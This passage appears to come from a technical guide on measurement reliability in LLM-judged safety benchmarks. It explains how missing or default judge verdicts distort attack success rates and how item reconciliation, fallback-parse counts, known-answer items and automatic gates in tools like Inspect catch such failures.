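The worst-case bounds depend on $m$, the number of missing verdicts, which a team has to get from the records of its run. Almost every pipeline keeps a *run status* and an item count, which might help. The run status is the final state that the software stores for a run, such as "success" or "error", and it shows how the process ended. A careful item count shows whether every planned item has exactly one record of the expected kind. Neither shows whether a label came from a judge. If a script catches every exception and stores a 0, all its judge calls can fail and it can still exit normally with one record per item.

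A run can also lose many verdicts even when every call succeeds. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of judge reliability, sent 612 requests in one experiment. All of them completed, and no reply was empty or cut off. The parser still rejected 211 replies (34%) because the judge had put its JSON inside a code block, which the study's fixed rules did not allow. With a neutral grading criterion, 188 of 306 replies were unreadable, compared with 23 of 306 with a strict one. Both halves of the experiment would have had a status of "success" despite this difference. The study reported these counts and kept every scheduled request in the denominator.

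### Three outcomes in Inspect

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a useful example because its documentation spells out what happens to each kind of failure. It calls an item a "sample" and a judge a "grader". The code that scores an item can end in one of three ways:

- It returns a score, which counts in the result.
- It raises an error, for example because the judge's API still fails after all retries. Inspect saves the error with the item, and the item gets no score.
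- It runs to the end without obtaining a verdict and marks the item as unscored. The item gets the value NaN, and Inspect leaves it out of the average.

Inspect's scoring policy works through a run of four items:

| Item | What happened | Stored value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Scoring raised an error | None | No |
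| 4 | The judge's grade was unreadable | NaN | No |

Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, or 0.5. It also reports a `scored_samples` count of 2 and an `unscored_samples` count of 1. These add up to only 3 because the item with the error is in neither count. The error appears only in that item's record, so a team that treats the sum of the two counts as the size of the run will overlook every item that failed with an error.

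If "correct" means a successful attack, the 0.5 is a verdict-only rate. The zero-filled rate is 25%, and the worst-case bounds are 25% and 75%. The team can calculate the zero-filled rate and the bounds only if it knows that it planned four items.

The policy leaves an unreadable grade unscored because it treats the judge as part of the measuring instrument. By contrast, Inspect's text-matching scorers mark the target model's own format errors as incorrect and keep them in the denominator. For an unreadable grade, Inspect stores the reason `grader_failed` and the judge's reply, so that someone can later check what the judge wrote.

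According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, Inspect's built-in graders make one request per judge and do not retry, whatever the reply. If a team uses a panel of judges, a grade needs votes from more than half the panel. An unreadable reply does not lower that threshold. For example, if one of three judges returns nonsense and the other two disagree, the item stays unscored.

### What happened before July 2026

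Inspect's built-in graders began scoring unreadable replies as NaN in version 0.3.245, released on 8 July 2026 (UK AISI, *Changelog*, 2026). Before that, they marked the item as incorrect, which is worth 0. Inspect had already begun leaving NaN scores out of the metrics and introduced the two counts in version 0.3.113, released on 16 July 2025.

The old rule could make a model look safer or less safe than it was. If a benchmark used "correct" for a successful attack, each unreadable reply lowered the ASR. In an example from Inspect's documentation, a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), "correct" means that the model behaved well, so unreadable replies would have made the target model look worse under the old rule.

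Several later versions closed gaps in the new rule:

| Version | Earlier behavior | New behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.253, 8 August 2026 | Retrying a set of runs could count an unscored item as 0 | The item stays unscored |
| 0.3.259, 16 August 2026 | If the judge's final grade was a letter not on offer, a grade from earlier in its reasoning could count instead | The item is unscored |
| 0.3.262, 2 September 2026 | The grade "CI", which runs together the letters for correct and incorrect, counted as correct | The item is unscored |
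| 0.3.262, 2 September 2026 | If a panel of judges was tied, the order of the judges decided the grade | The item is unscored |

Two teams that used Inspect in the summer of 2026 with the same judge and prompts could therefore have treated the same reply differently. If a paper names the software but not the version, readers can't tell which treatment applied. Rescoring an old log with a newer version can also change the metrics and the number of scored items, according to the changelog.

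### Runs that end in "success" with items missing

The `fail_on_error` setting sets the limit on how many errors a run can have before its status becomes "error". By default, the first item with an error stops the run, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. A value below 1 sets the share of items that may fail, and a value above 1 sets the number. If the setting is `False`, errors never make the run fail.

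The strict default is safe but impractical for a run with thousands of API calls, where one persistent timeout would stop the whole run, so many teams will have good reason to allow some errors. Suppose a team sets the limit to 0.1 for a benchmark of 400 items, 120 of which the judge would label harmful. The judge call fails on 40 of those 120, perhaps because long responses are more likely to time out. That is exactly 10% of all items, which is within the limit, so the run ends in "success". Inspect reports 80 harmful responses out of 360, an ASR of 22.2% instead of 30%.

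Errors within the limit are only one of the ways to lose items without losing the "success" status:

| What happened | Where the loss is visible |
|---|---|
| Errors stayed within the limit, or the limit was off | The error field of each item |
| The judge's grade was unreadable | `unscored_samples` |
| A custom scorer returned nothing at all | Only in the absence of a score for the item |
| Some of an item's repeats were unscored | The scores of the individual repeats |
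| The target model's run broke off, and Inspect scored what there was | The item has both an error and a score |

Unscored items never count towards the error limit, because the scoring process still finishes. Inspect does not treat a model's refusal as an error by default, and an empty reply contains no grade to read. A judge that refuses to grade anything could therefore produce a "successful" run with 400 unscored items. A newer setting, `fail_on_refusal`, turns refusals into errors. A team can apply it to the judge alone, which makes sense in a safety benchmark because a refusal by the target model is a valid result.

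The last row of the table comes from the `score_on_error` option. It suits tests in which a crash counts as a failure, such as when a coding agent breaks its own environment. It is risky in a safety benchmark because, if an agent's API connection drops halfway through an attack, the judge grades only the harmless first half and labels it safe. In the four-item example, if item 3 had failed at this earlier stage and its partial result had been scored as incorrect, the accuracy would have been 1/3 instead of 1/2.

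Before version 0.3.252, released in August 2026, this option also inflated `completed_samples`, which counted every item that had a score, including items that had failed but were scored anyway. The field now counts only items that finished without an error.

### Averages that hide an unscored repeat

Inspect can run each item several times (called "epochs") and combine the scores into one per item. By default, it averages only the repeats that have a score, so an item with one correct repeat and one unscored repeat gets a combined score of 1.0. Inspect counts scored and unscored items after combining the scores, so it counts this item as scored despite the unscored repeat.

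Suppose a benchmark runs 400 items five times each, and the judge returns one unreadable grade per item. A fifth of the 2,000 verdicts are missing, but `unscored_samples` is 0. The missing verdicts can still change an item's score. An item with three harmful responses out of five should score 0.6. If the unreadable grade is for one of those three, two of the four remaining responses are harmful and the item scores 0.5.

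With the default mean, an item adds to the summary's unscored count only when all of its repeats are unscored. The log keeps the original score of every repeat, so the team can count the unscored repeats there.

The `pass_at` method of combining repeats estimates the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, which is close to how some jailbreak studies define the ASR. Before version 0.3.221 (May 2026), it gave an item the full score of 1.0 if fewer than $k$ repeats had been scored. For a benchmark that coded successful attacks as 1, missing verdicts would have raised the ASR.

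### Logs that still say "started"

If the process stops suddenly, for example because the computer runs out of memory or loses power, Inspect cannot write a final status, and the log's status remains "started". The log may also lack finished items that Inspect had not yet saved to it. Inspect keeps those items in a separate database for three days after the process ends, and a recovery command can merge them into a new log. By default, recovery marks items that were in progress as cancelled and gives the new log the status "error", so that a later retry runs those items again.

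This can turn into a loop if a few items hang every time. For such cases, Inspect's `--incomplete-action error` option records the unfinished items as permanent errors. If every expected item then has a final record, the recovered log gets the status "success".

But after a provider outage, most items may have been in progress, and the same option would mark the run as successful even though it has few verdicts. A second option, `--incomplete-max`, guards against this. With a value of 0.1, manual recovery stops without writing anything if more than 10% of the expected items were in progress. Automatic recovery runs those items again instead. The user has to choose the limit, and a value of 1.0 means one item, not 100%.

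The guard counts only items that were in progress when the process died, but items that had already failed also keep their errors in the recovered log. Suppose a run of 400 items has no error limit, and an outage causes 60 items to fail before somebody kills the process with another 20 in progress. Those 20 are below the guard's limit of 40, so recovery can produce a "success" log in which 80 items have errors.

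A log can look complete even when some items never started. Before Inspect version 0.3.263, in September 2026, an operator could end a run early in a way that left queued items without any record. Inspect treated the log as complete and reused it the next time the team started the same set of runs, so those items never ran. Comparing the log with the list of planned items would have shown which were missing.

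### Matching records to planned items

Checking item counts requires a list of items that is finalized before the run starts. If a team takes its denominator from the results file instead, an item that left no record is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so the results look complete. With the list, the team can give every item an identifier and check which identifiers reach each stage.

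Here is how this might look for a 400-item benchmark whose pipeline stores "safe" by default:

| Stage | Distinct items | Explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 400 | |
| Sent to the judge | 396 | Four calls to the target model failed |
| Reply returned | 388 | Eight judge calls timed out |
| Verdict parsed | 371 | The judge refused 6 items and gave unreadable replies for 11 |
| Label stored | 400 | The pipeline added 29 default labels |

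The first and last counts agree, so a check that compares only those two would pass. However, 29 parsed verdicts are missing, which puts the worst-case bounds 7.25 percentage points apart. Having more labels than verdicts is a clear sign that some labels were assigned by default. The team can also use the breakdown to decide what to do next, since the 4 failed target calls need a new attack, while the other 25 items have a response that can still be graded.

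Counting records without looking at their identifiers is not enough, because a duplicate can make up for a missing item. If $a$ planned items have no record and the file contains $d$ surplus copies of other items, the number of records is

$$N - a + d$$

This equals $N$ whenever $a = d$, which can easily happen in resumed runs. Suppose a script crashes after grading 250 of 400 items, but its last checkpoint was at item 240. After the restart, it grades items 241 to 250 again. Later, ten other judge calls fail and leave no record. The file then has 400 records, 250 from before the crash and 150 from after it, but they cover only 390 different items.

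If the judge would have labelled 120 of the 400 responses harmful, and the ten missing ones are all harmful while the ten duplicates are safe, the ASR computed from the file is 110/400, or 27.5%. If the duplicates are harmful and the missing responses are safe, it is 130/400, or 32.5%. In both cases the total is still 400, so $m$ appears to be 0 and the team would publish a single number without bounds.

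*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), a study of cooperation between AI agents, gives a fuller account. Its records list the 25,920 accepted responses that the study needed, 5 duplicates that the researchers excluded, 44 transport errors and 4 requests with no recorded result. These add up to 25,973 entries, so counting every entry as a response would have overstated the number accepted by 53. The duplicates came from an early trial in which the parser rejected every reply because the JSON was inside a code block. For each affected task, the researchers kept the first response to arrive, whatever its content. A benchmark needs a rule like this before anyone sees the labels, because two gradings of the same response may disagree.

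Preventing duplicates is better than removing them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) saved every response before parsing it, under a key made up of the model, the medical case, the patient's described identity and several other settings. When a run resumed, the script skipped keys that already had a response. It wrote each record to a temporary file and then renamed the file, so that a crash could not leave half a record under a valid key. A separate script counted corrupt, partial and invalid records and moved them to a quarantine folder for inspection, and the study requested those responses again.

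Each identifier also has to refer to the same request in every attempt. Until version 0.3.258, in August 2026, one of Inspect's dataset loaders could shuffle the items and then number them by position. Without a fixed random seed, item 17 might be the keylogger request in the first attempt and a phishing request in the retry. The retry would then keep the old result for item 17 and skip the phishing request. All 400 identifiers could appear exactly once even though some requests had run twice and others not at all. According to the changelog, this silently corrupted retries. An identifier calculated from the text of the request would avoid the problem.

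### Published reconciliations

Few papers publish enough counts to trace every planned item, though a reader can sometimes work out the planned number from the study's design. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part*, tested how well language models put the topics of a course in order. They used four test conditions, ten sets of topics and 20 repetitions, which makes 800 planned runs. A reader also needs to know where any losses occurred. In a study of this size, eight failed runs would be only 1% of the total, but 4% of a single condition's 200 runs if they all occurred there.

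*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) reports where its missing results occurred. The study tested a pipeline of several language-model calls on evidence of varying quality. It planned and logged 720 calls, but its final dataset has only 713 rows because 7 calls ended in connection or timeout errors. Three of these calls were in the condition with clean evidence and four in the one with noisy, conflicting evidence. The study also lists the pipeline stage of each missing row and reports 58 to 60 rows for each combination of condition and stage, so no combination lost more than two.

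Its log still labels both failed calls and unreadable replies "parser-invalid". The log lists 250 such calls and the final dataset lists 243, because the log includes seven failed calls that left the parser with no reply to read. This makes little difference here, since the 470 readable replies are 65.3% of all 720 calls and 65.9% of the 713 that returned a reply. After a serious outage, however, the label could lead a team to look for a fault in its parser when the calls themselves had failed.

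*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of judges that pass uncertain cases to another judge, separates these causes. It separately counts failures while the provider was generating a reply, replies that arrived with a 200 status but broke the required format, and transport failures. Every attempted item stays in the main denominator, and an item without a valid verdict after three attempts counts against the judge. That is reasonable in a test of judges, because a judge that doesn't answer is useless. The three counts are worth copying in a safety benchmark, but the scoring rule would be zero-filling there, and the target model would benefit from the judge's failure.

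### Complete counts without usable results

A count by identifier can pass even when no item has a usable result, if the check doesn't look at what the records contain. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) tests how well a memory system finds stored information for a language model that answers questions. In two runs, the account reached a usage limit, and the provider returned its limit message as the answer to all 500 questions. The researchers' check counted blank answers, but the limit message was not blank, so both runs passed. They discarded the results, repeated the runs, and changed the check to count anything that was not an answer.

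The same failure could happen with the judge, which could return 500 copies of a limit message instead of verdicts. Every item would have been sent and would have a reply. The team would catch the error during parsing, provided the parser accepted only the allowed verdicts and the team counted how many it found.

In another run from the same study, a wrong key caused the memory system to pass no memories to the language model for any of the 500 questions. The model answered anyway, and the logs showed no error. The researchers now check how many memories were retrieved before they grade a run. The equivalent failure in a safety benchmark would be a judge prompt that is missing the target model's response. The judge might well answer "safe" every time, in the correct format. Counting replies or verdicts would not catch this, but checking that each judge prompt contains the saved response would.

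The verdicts can also come from the wrong model. If the scoring code doesn't specify a judge and the team hasn't assigned a model to the judge's role, Inspect's built-in graders use the model being evaluated to grade its own responses. The run can still end in "success" with a readable verdict for every item. A team can mark the role as required so that Inspect raises an error instead.

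## Counting fallback parses and testing the judge on known answers

A run can finish with a status of "success" and a full item count even when many of its labels are defaults. Garware and Zisad point out that when a parsing failure is the cause, the only way to find it is to compare the raw replies with what the parser expected, which few researchers do. Nobody can reread every reply in a large benchmark, but the pipeline can record which rule produced each label. The run's count of fallback parses is the number of labels produced by anything other than the strict rule, and it requires no extra model calls.

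### What each record has to keep

Suppose the judge's reply about the keylogger code stopped at the token limit and the pipeline stored the default label. A useful record of that item might look like this:

```
{
  "item_id":          "cyber-017",
  "judge_requested":  "judge-latest",
  "judge_returned":   "judge-2026-09",
  "http_status":      200,
  "stop_reason":      "max_tokens",
  "raw_reply":        "{'reason': 'The response opens with a warning, then",
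  "parse_rule":       "default",
  "label":            0
}
```

The last line alone looks like a safe response. The other fields show that the call worked, the judge reached its output limit, and the code assigned the 0.

| Field | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|
| Raw judge reply | To find misread verdicts, and to parse the reply again without paying for a new call |
| Stop reason | To distinguish a finished reply from a refusal or a reply cut off at the limit |
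| HTTP status | To distinguish a failed call from an unreadable reply |
| Parsing rule | To count looser matches and default labels |
| Judge model that replied | To notice a backup model or a new version |

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score school essays and saved the exact request and response for all 110,571 calls, along with request IDs and service headers. The study reports that the parser could read 100% of the replies, but some judges gave scores that the scale did not allow, such as 100 on a scale with steps of 40, and the code moved these to the nearest allowed score. Those are fallback parses under the definition used here, and the 100% figure does not distinguish them. They can still be counted because the study kept the original values.

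The judge's name needs two fields because the name in the request is often an alias that the provider can switch to a newer model. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026) recorded the alias and the provider that answered, but not the exact version, so they could not confirm that the same version had answered when they later repeated four failed trials.

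*Best Practices for Evaluations*, Inspect Evals' guide for benchmarks built on Inspect, recommends checking explicitly for a missing value, because the shorter Python test `if not reply` treats an empty string the same as no reply. An empty string may be a refusal, while no reply usually means the call failed. The guide also warns that when Inspect combines repeats of an item, it averages the score by default but not the metadata. A metric that reads fallback marks from the metadata will therefore be wrong for any run with repeats, so the mark should be part of the score.

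The team should count the uses of each parsing rule separately, since removing a code block is harmless but a default label means that the verdict is missing. A record with no parsing rule should also count as a fallback parse. Bellibatlu and colleagues apply the same principle to their dataset, where an automatic check fails if it cannot read its data.

### Why the count has to be kept per run

Suppose a team completes 300 runs of 400 items each and finds 600 fallback parses, all of them default labels. That is 0.5% of the 120,000 items, and whether it is negligible depends on how the parses are spread across the runs. The last column of the table assumes a correct ASR of 30% and verdicts that go missing at random.

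| Where the 600 default labels fall | Width of the worst-case bounds in an affected run | ASR in an affected run |
|---|---|---|
| Two in every run | 0.5 points | 29.85% |
| 200 in each of three runs | 50 points | 15% |

Two missing verdicts would rarely change a decision. In the other case, three target models look twice as safe as they are, even though the pooled rate is still 0.5%.

Hirota and colleagues report this kind of concentration in a study that did not test safety. Panels of 50 language-model agents estimated a time of day and revised their estimates over many rounds after seeing their neighbours' estimates. If an agent's request kept failing, the software carried its previous estimate forward and marked it as a fallback. Like a default label of "safe", the carried-forward estimate stands in for a reply that never arrived. In a second task, the agents scored short passages of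 writing.

| Trials | Fallback rate |
|---|---|
| Clock task, average for each condition | 0 to 3.18% |
| Clock task, worst single trial | 37.87% |
| Scoring task, all 112 trials kept | 0% |

A rate of 37.87% is 587 of the 1,550 estimates in a trial of the usual length. One such trial and eleven clean ones would average about 3.2%, which few people would investigate. The fallbacks did little harm here, since excluding the marked estimates changed none of the main clock results. They would matter more in a safety benchmark, where every default label of "safe" can only lower the ASR.

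The 0% fallback rate for the scoring task covers only the trials that remained after exclusions. Of the 135 original scoring trials, 23 produced no usable data, and Hirota and colleagues excluded four more, mostly replies with long gaps or no valid start, which they then replaced. A team that reports fallback rates should include the runs it discarded. The scoring parser was also so lenient that a low fallback count is weak evidence that it read the scores correctly. It took the first whole number from 1 to 100, whatever else the reply contained. If an agent had written "Judge 12: 85", the parser would have stored 12 without marking a fallback.

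Losses can be just as uneven between judges. Three of the four safety judges that Weng and colleagues tested returned readable JSON on every call. The fourth, Gemini 3 Flash, returned malformed JSON in 153 of 735 comparisons that used a reworded policy (21%), and unreadable replies had already eliminated 55 other items. The average across all four judges would be only about 5%.

A breakdown of parse errors can also use the wrong variable. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade six target models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests, using 12 differently worded judge prompts. Of 28,812 judgments, 4.6% were parse errors. The rate was between 3.6% and 5.4% for every prompt, so the errors looked roughly random. Zhang then calculated how much each target model's harmful-response rate varied across the 12 prompts when parse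 errors were excluded, when they were counted as safe, and when they were counted as harmful.

| Target model | Excluded | Counted as safe | Counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 25.0 points | 24.9 | 25.2 |
| MiniMax M2 | 4.2 points | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.1 points | 2.2 | 5.5 |

Counting the errors as safe changed no model's figure by more than 0.3 points, so a team that tried only this method would have seen no problem. Counting them as harmful more than doubled the figures for MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1. Zhang links the larger increases to target models' higher parse-error rates, which a breakdown by prompt cannot show. The exact numbers need some caution, because the paper reports a range of 18.6 points for another target model, GLM-5, in its main results but 6.4 points in this check.

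### Separating failures by cause

A count for each run shows which runs need attention, but the remedy depends on the cause. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the mix of causes varied widely between judges, even though they all received the same 5,172 items.

| Judge | Provider failure | Malformed 200 reply | Transport failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 24 | 117 | 33 | 174 (3.4%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77 | 0 | 1 | 78 (1.5%) |
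| Qwen3.8 27B | 2 | 10 | 1 | 13 (0.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 (0.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (0.02%) |

A better parser would not have helped GPT-OSS 120B, which never sent a malformed reply with a 200 status. It might have helped Qwen3.6, since two-thirds of its failures were malformed replies. The required format included probabilities that added up to 1, so some of these replies may still have contained a readable verdict. Qwen3.6 was the only hosted text-generating judge that had to return JSON without an enforced schema, which may explain part of the difference.

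Qwen3.6's failures also clustered. The judges saw each pair of answers twice, in both orders. For Qwen3.6, at least one of the two replies was unusable for 8.7% of the pairs from a general preference benchmark and 24.9% of those from a harder one. These failures almost produced a false finding, because averaging the verdicts from both orders seemed to lower Qwen3.6's accuracy by a statistically significant 3.2 points. According to the failure records, 67 pairs that Qwen3.6 had judged correctly in the first order counted as errors because its reply for the second order was unusable.

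### Testing the judge on known answers

Some failures leave the fallback count at zero, such as a judge prompt that lacks the target model's response. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a small open-weight judge called Laya English returned a valid verdict for all 18,006 requests, but its accuracy on pairs of answers was no better than guessing. Easy control items revealed this weakness, as Laya English got only 68 of 108 simple answer checks right, while 14 of the 15 main language-model judges got all 108.

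Known-answer items are responses whose correct labels the team already knows. The team sends them through the same judge prompt, judge and parser as the real items, and leaves the resulting labels out of the ASR. This test covers more than unit tests do. Inspect Evals recommends unit tests for text patterns and fallback paths, and a "gold solver" that supplies correct answers to check the scoring code. These checks can catch coding errors before a run, but not an outage halfway through it.

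If the pipeline's default label is "safe", most of the known-answer items should be harmful, because a known-safe response passes even when every judge call fails. A few known-safe items are still worth including to catch a pipeline that labels everything harmful.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) shows how a one-sided test set can mislead. Its judge helped decide whether citations were real, but the first test set was 88% real citations, with six fabricated ones. The pipeline matched the human labels 96% of the time, above the 90% that the study had required in advance. Answering "real" every time would have scored 88%, just four fewer correct citations, and chance could explain that difference (p = 0.125). The author then labelled 150 more citations from a sample with a larger share of fabrications, and on these the pipeline clearly did better than always answering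 "real".

Bellibatlu and colleagues fixed a similar flaw in an early version of their dataset. The correct candidate always came first, and most judges got a perfect consistency score that reflected only this layout. The dataset now contains each pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first candidate is right half the time.

Safety teams can take known-answer items from the 596 human-labelled HarmBench responses that Gao used, nearly half of which are harmful. The best choices are responses on which all the human labels agree and which the judge has graded correctly in several trial calls. The items are meant to test the pipeline, and borderline ones would cause false alarms. If the judge normally misses 5% of harmful items, a working pipeline would grade 30 harmful items all correctly only 21% of the time.

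### How many known-answer items are needed

Suppose a share $f$ of judge calls fails at random and the pipeline stores "safe" each time. A known-harmful item then passes with probability $1-f$, and $k$ such items all pass with probability

$$(1-f)^k$$

To have a 95% chance of at least one failure among them, the team needs

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

which is roughly $3/f$ when $f$ is small.

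| Share of calls that fail | Chance that 30 items all pass | Items needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 2% | 55% | 149 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |

Thirty known-answer items are enough to catch a gross failure or a parser that consistently misreads "unsafe" as "safe", but they are likely to miss occasional failures. Detecting a 1% failure rate reliably would take 299 extra judge calls in a benchmark that needs only 400, whereas counting fallback parses finds the four or so default labels directly.

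Only the harmful items count towards $k$. With 15 harmful and 15 safe items, a 10% failure rate would go unnoticed 21% of the time. The team can make the safe items count too by checking which parsing rule produced their labels, since a default label is a failure even when it happens to be correct.

The controls in *JEV-as-a-Judge* illustrate these odds. Besides the 108 answer checks, each judge graded 64 simple questions about whether a text supported a claim. GPT-OSS 120B got all 172 right even though 78 of its 5,172 outputs were unusable. If failures were random, a perfect score would have had about a 7% chance. The judge may have been lucky, or its failures may have fallen mainly on harder items. Qwen3.6 missed 6 of the 172, close to the 5.8 expected from random failures, although some of the six may have been wrong verdicts instead of missing ones.

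Failures often aren't random, so the known-answer items should resemble the responses most likely to cause them. A short item about fraud won't reveal that a provider's filter blocks malware, or that the judge's replies to long responses get cut off. HarmBench has seven categories, so 28 harmful items would allow four in each. That is enough to detect a category in which every judge call fails, but if only half the calls fail, all four items will still pass about 6% of the time.

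If the team sends all its known-answer items at the start, they will pass before the quota runs out. Inserting one after every ten real items would add 40 calls to a 400-item run, and any outage that affects 11 calls in a row would hit at least one of them. Caching has to be off for these items, or the pipeline may reuse an old verdict. They test only the judge's side of the pipeline, because they use saved responses and never call the target model.

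### Known-answer items in published studies

The published examples with language-model judges come from outside safety benchmarks. Sunkavalli chose 12 fixed essays and had every judge score them at the start of data collection, at the change of day, and at the end. Partway through the study, a provider withdrew access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which then failed on all 12 essays. Sunkavalli notes that this was easy to detect because the service refused the requests. If a pipeline had turned the refused requests into default labels, however, the 12 essays might have been the first sign of the failure.

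*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses known-answer items as part of a system that monitors an AI product over time. When a judge's scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed. Li mixes in fixed, human-labeled items at regular intervals and has the current judge score them again. Changes in the product can't affect these items, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. The method detected a switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 test runs and never attributed the change to the product. It compares the judge's current gap from the human labels with its gap at the start, so the judge doesn't have to get every item right.

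Checking such items continuously increases the risk of false alarms. Li found that a standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences in which nothing had changed. Li instead keeps running totals that start at 1 and have no tendency to grow while the judge stays the same. The probability that such a total ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however often someone looks. For one score watched in two directions, an overall false-alarm limit of 5% allows 2.5% per direction, which puts the threshold at 40. In a single benchmark run, if the judge reliably gets the items right, any failure is a reason to open the record and read the reply.

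Known-answer items can also reveal changes in the judge that a fallback count would miss. In Sunkavalli's study, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered essay scores by an average of 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, although the parser could read every reply from both versions. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would detect four of the study's five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

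## Blocking unreliable results automatically across many runs

Someone has to read the output of these checks, which is manageable for one run. But a team that tests 30 models against ten attacks has 300 runs, and a warning in one run's log will probably go unread. A *gate* is an automatic rule that withholds a run's result until specified checks pass, so that the ASR can't appear in a table or influence a release decision before then.

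### The gate step by step

In the sketch below, `plan` holds everything the team fixed before the run: the list of items, the judge, the limits and the number of attempts.

```
function gate(run, plan):
    problem = first_problem(run, plan)
    if problem is none:
        return RELEASE, rate, worst-case bounds, all counts
    if another attempt could fix it and attempts remain:
        return RERUN, problem
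    return WITHHOLD, problem             # stored as "no result"
```

function first_problem(run, plan):
    if run.status is not "success":                  return "unfinished"
    if run.item_ids differ from plan.item_ids
       or any item_id appears twice:                 return "records"
    if any judge_returned differs from plan.judge:   return "judge changed"
    for group in (whole run, each category):
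        if missing_verdicts(group) > limit(group):   return "missing verdicts"
    if loose_parses(run) > plan.loose_limit:         return "loose parses"
    if known_answer_failures(run) > plan.known_limit: return "known answers"
    return none
```

The status and the identifiers come first because the later counts are of little use if the run is unfinished or its records don't match the plan. `missing_verdicts` includes default labels, and the gate limits it in each category as well as in the whole run, since one category can lose most of its verdicts while the total stays small. A multilingual benchmark also needs a limit for each language, because Katzy and colleagues found that judges' output failures could rise sharply in particular combinations of model, language and prompt.

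The limits depend on how the team will use the result. For a fixed maximum ASR, the pass rule given earlier sets how many verdicts a run can be missing. For comparisons, the team can start from the smallest difference it cares about. If it wants missing verdicts to add at most 2 percentage points of uncertainty to the difference between two models, each model can be missing at most 1% of its verdicts, or 4 out of 400.

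With that limit, the earlier 400-item run with 29 default labels doesn't pass. The gate returns "rerun", and the team grades the 25 saved responses again and repeats the 4 attacks whose target calls failed. Suppose the judge refuses the same 6 items again but every other item gets a verdict. Six is still over the limit, so once the attempts run out, the gate withholds the result until a second judge or a person has graded at least two of them.

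A withheld run needs a stored value that later code cannot treat as a rate. If the team stores a 0, the run with the worst failures goes to the top of a table sorted by safety. For single items, Inspect's use of NaN for unreadable grades is a suitable model, and UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* shows how to attach a reason to it. For a whole run, a separate field set to "released" or "no result" is safer than NaN alone, which a threshold test can still turn into a 0. Code that reads the rate should stop with an error unless the field is "released".

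*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends testing AI agents with a data format that can't express certain faulty results, such as an attack that never reached the agent, and with checks that raise visible errors. Three of the four defects it describes made systems look riskier than they were or pointed to the wrong cause for a loss of usefulness. A gate that examined only suspiciously low ASRs would miss errors like these, so every run should go through the same checks.

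### Which check catches which failure

The table assumes a pipeline that catches exceptions, stores a default label and carries on.

| Failure | Run status | Item identifiers | Missing verdicts and fallback parses | Known-answer items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota ends mid-run | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches if the items are spread through the run |
| Outage labelled as a refusal by the target model | Misses | Misses | Catches only if the count uses the saved error codes | Misses |
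| Unreadable judge reply given a default label | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches if it happens often |
| Loose parser reads the wrong word | Misses | Misses | Catches if the loose rule counts as a fallback | Catches if the parser errs consistently |
| Judge refusal | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches if an item covers the refused topic |
| Crash | Catches | Catches | Catches if the count starts from the plan | Usually misses |
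| Duplicates after a resumed run | Misses | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Silently substituted judge | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches if the new judge grades them differently |

Checking run status detects only the crash. Counting missing verdicts and fallback parses detects the most failures, but it depends on accurate records. A count based on labels alone would have missed Erdem's overload errors, which were stored as REFUSED. Known-answer items would also have missed them, because those items never call the target model. A gate can catch such errors only if the pipeline saves the error code of every target call and counts items whose calls failed as missing.

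The parser row has a similar gap. PandaGuard's normal rule is to take the first bracketed number, so taking the wrong one doesn't count as a fallback parse. Known-answer items will reveal the problem if the judge often quotes bracketed numbers, but a rare misreading will probably go undetected.

The most direct way to detect a substituted judge is to check the model name that the provider returns with each reply. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, studied how language models combine reports that share a source, and their software stopped a block of requests if the returned name changed. Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, checked the model version in all 724 usage records of their negotiating agents and found that it never changed. Neither study tested safety, but both checks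 would work for a judge.

A provider could change a model without changing the name it returns. Shao and colleagues report that they could not obtain a permanent identifier for the model's weights or build. Microsoft's PyRIT identifies each scorer by a hash, a short code computed from the model name, prompts and settings. The hash changes when the team changes its own configuration, but presumably not when the provider changes the model behind the name.

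The table omits judges that read a response but grade it wrongly, because a run full of wrong verdicts can pass every check. Catching these errors requires comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. For attacks that make many attempts, *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several responses that the judge flags for each request, instead of stopping at the first.

### Warning or withholding

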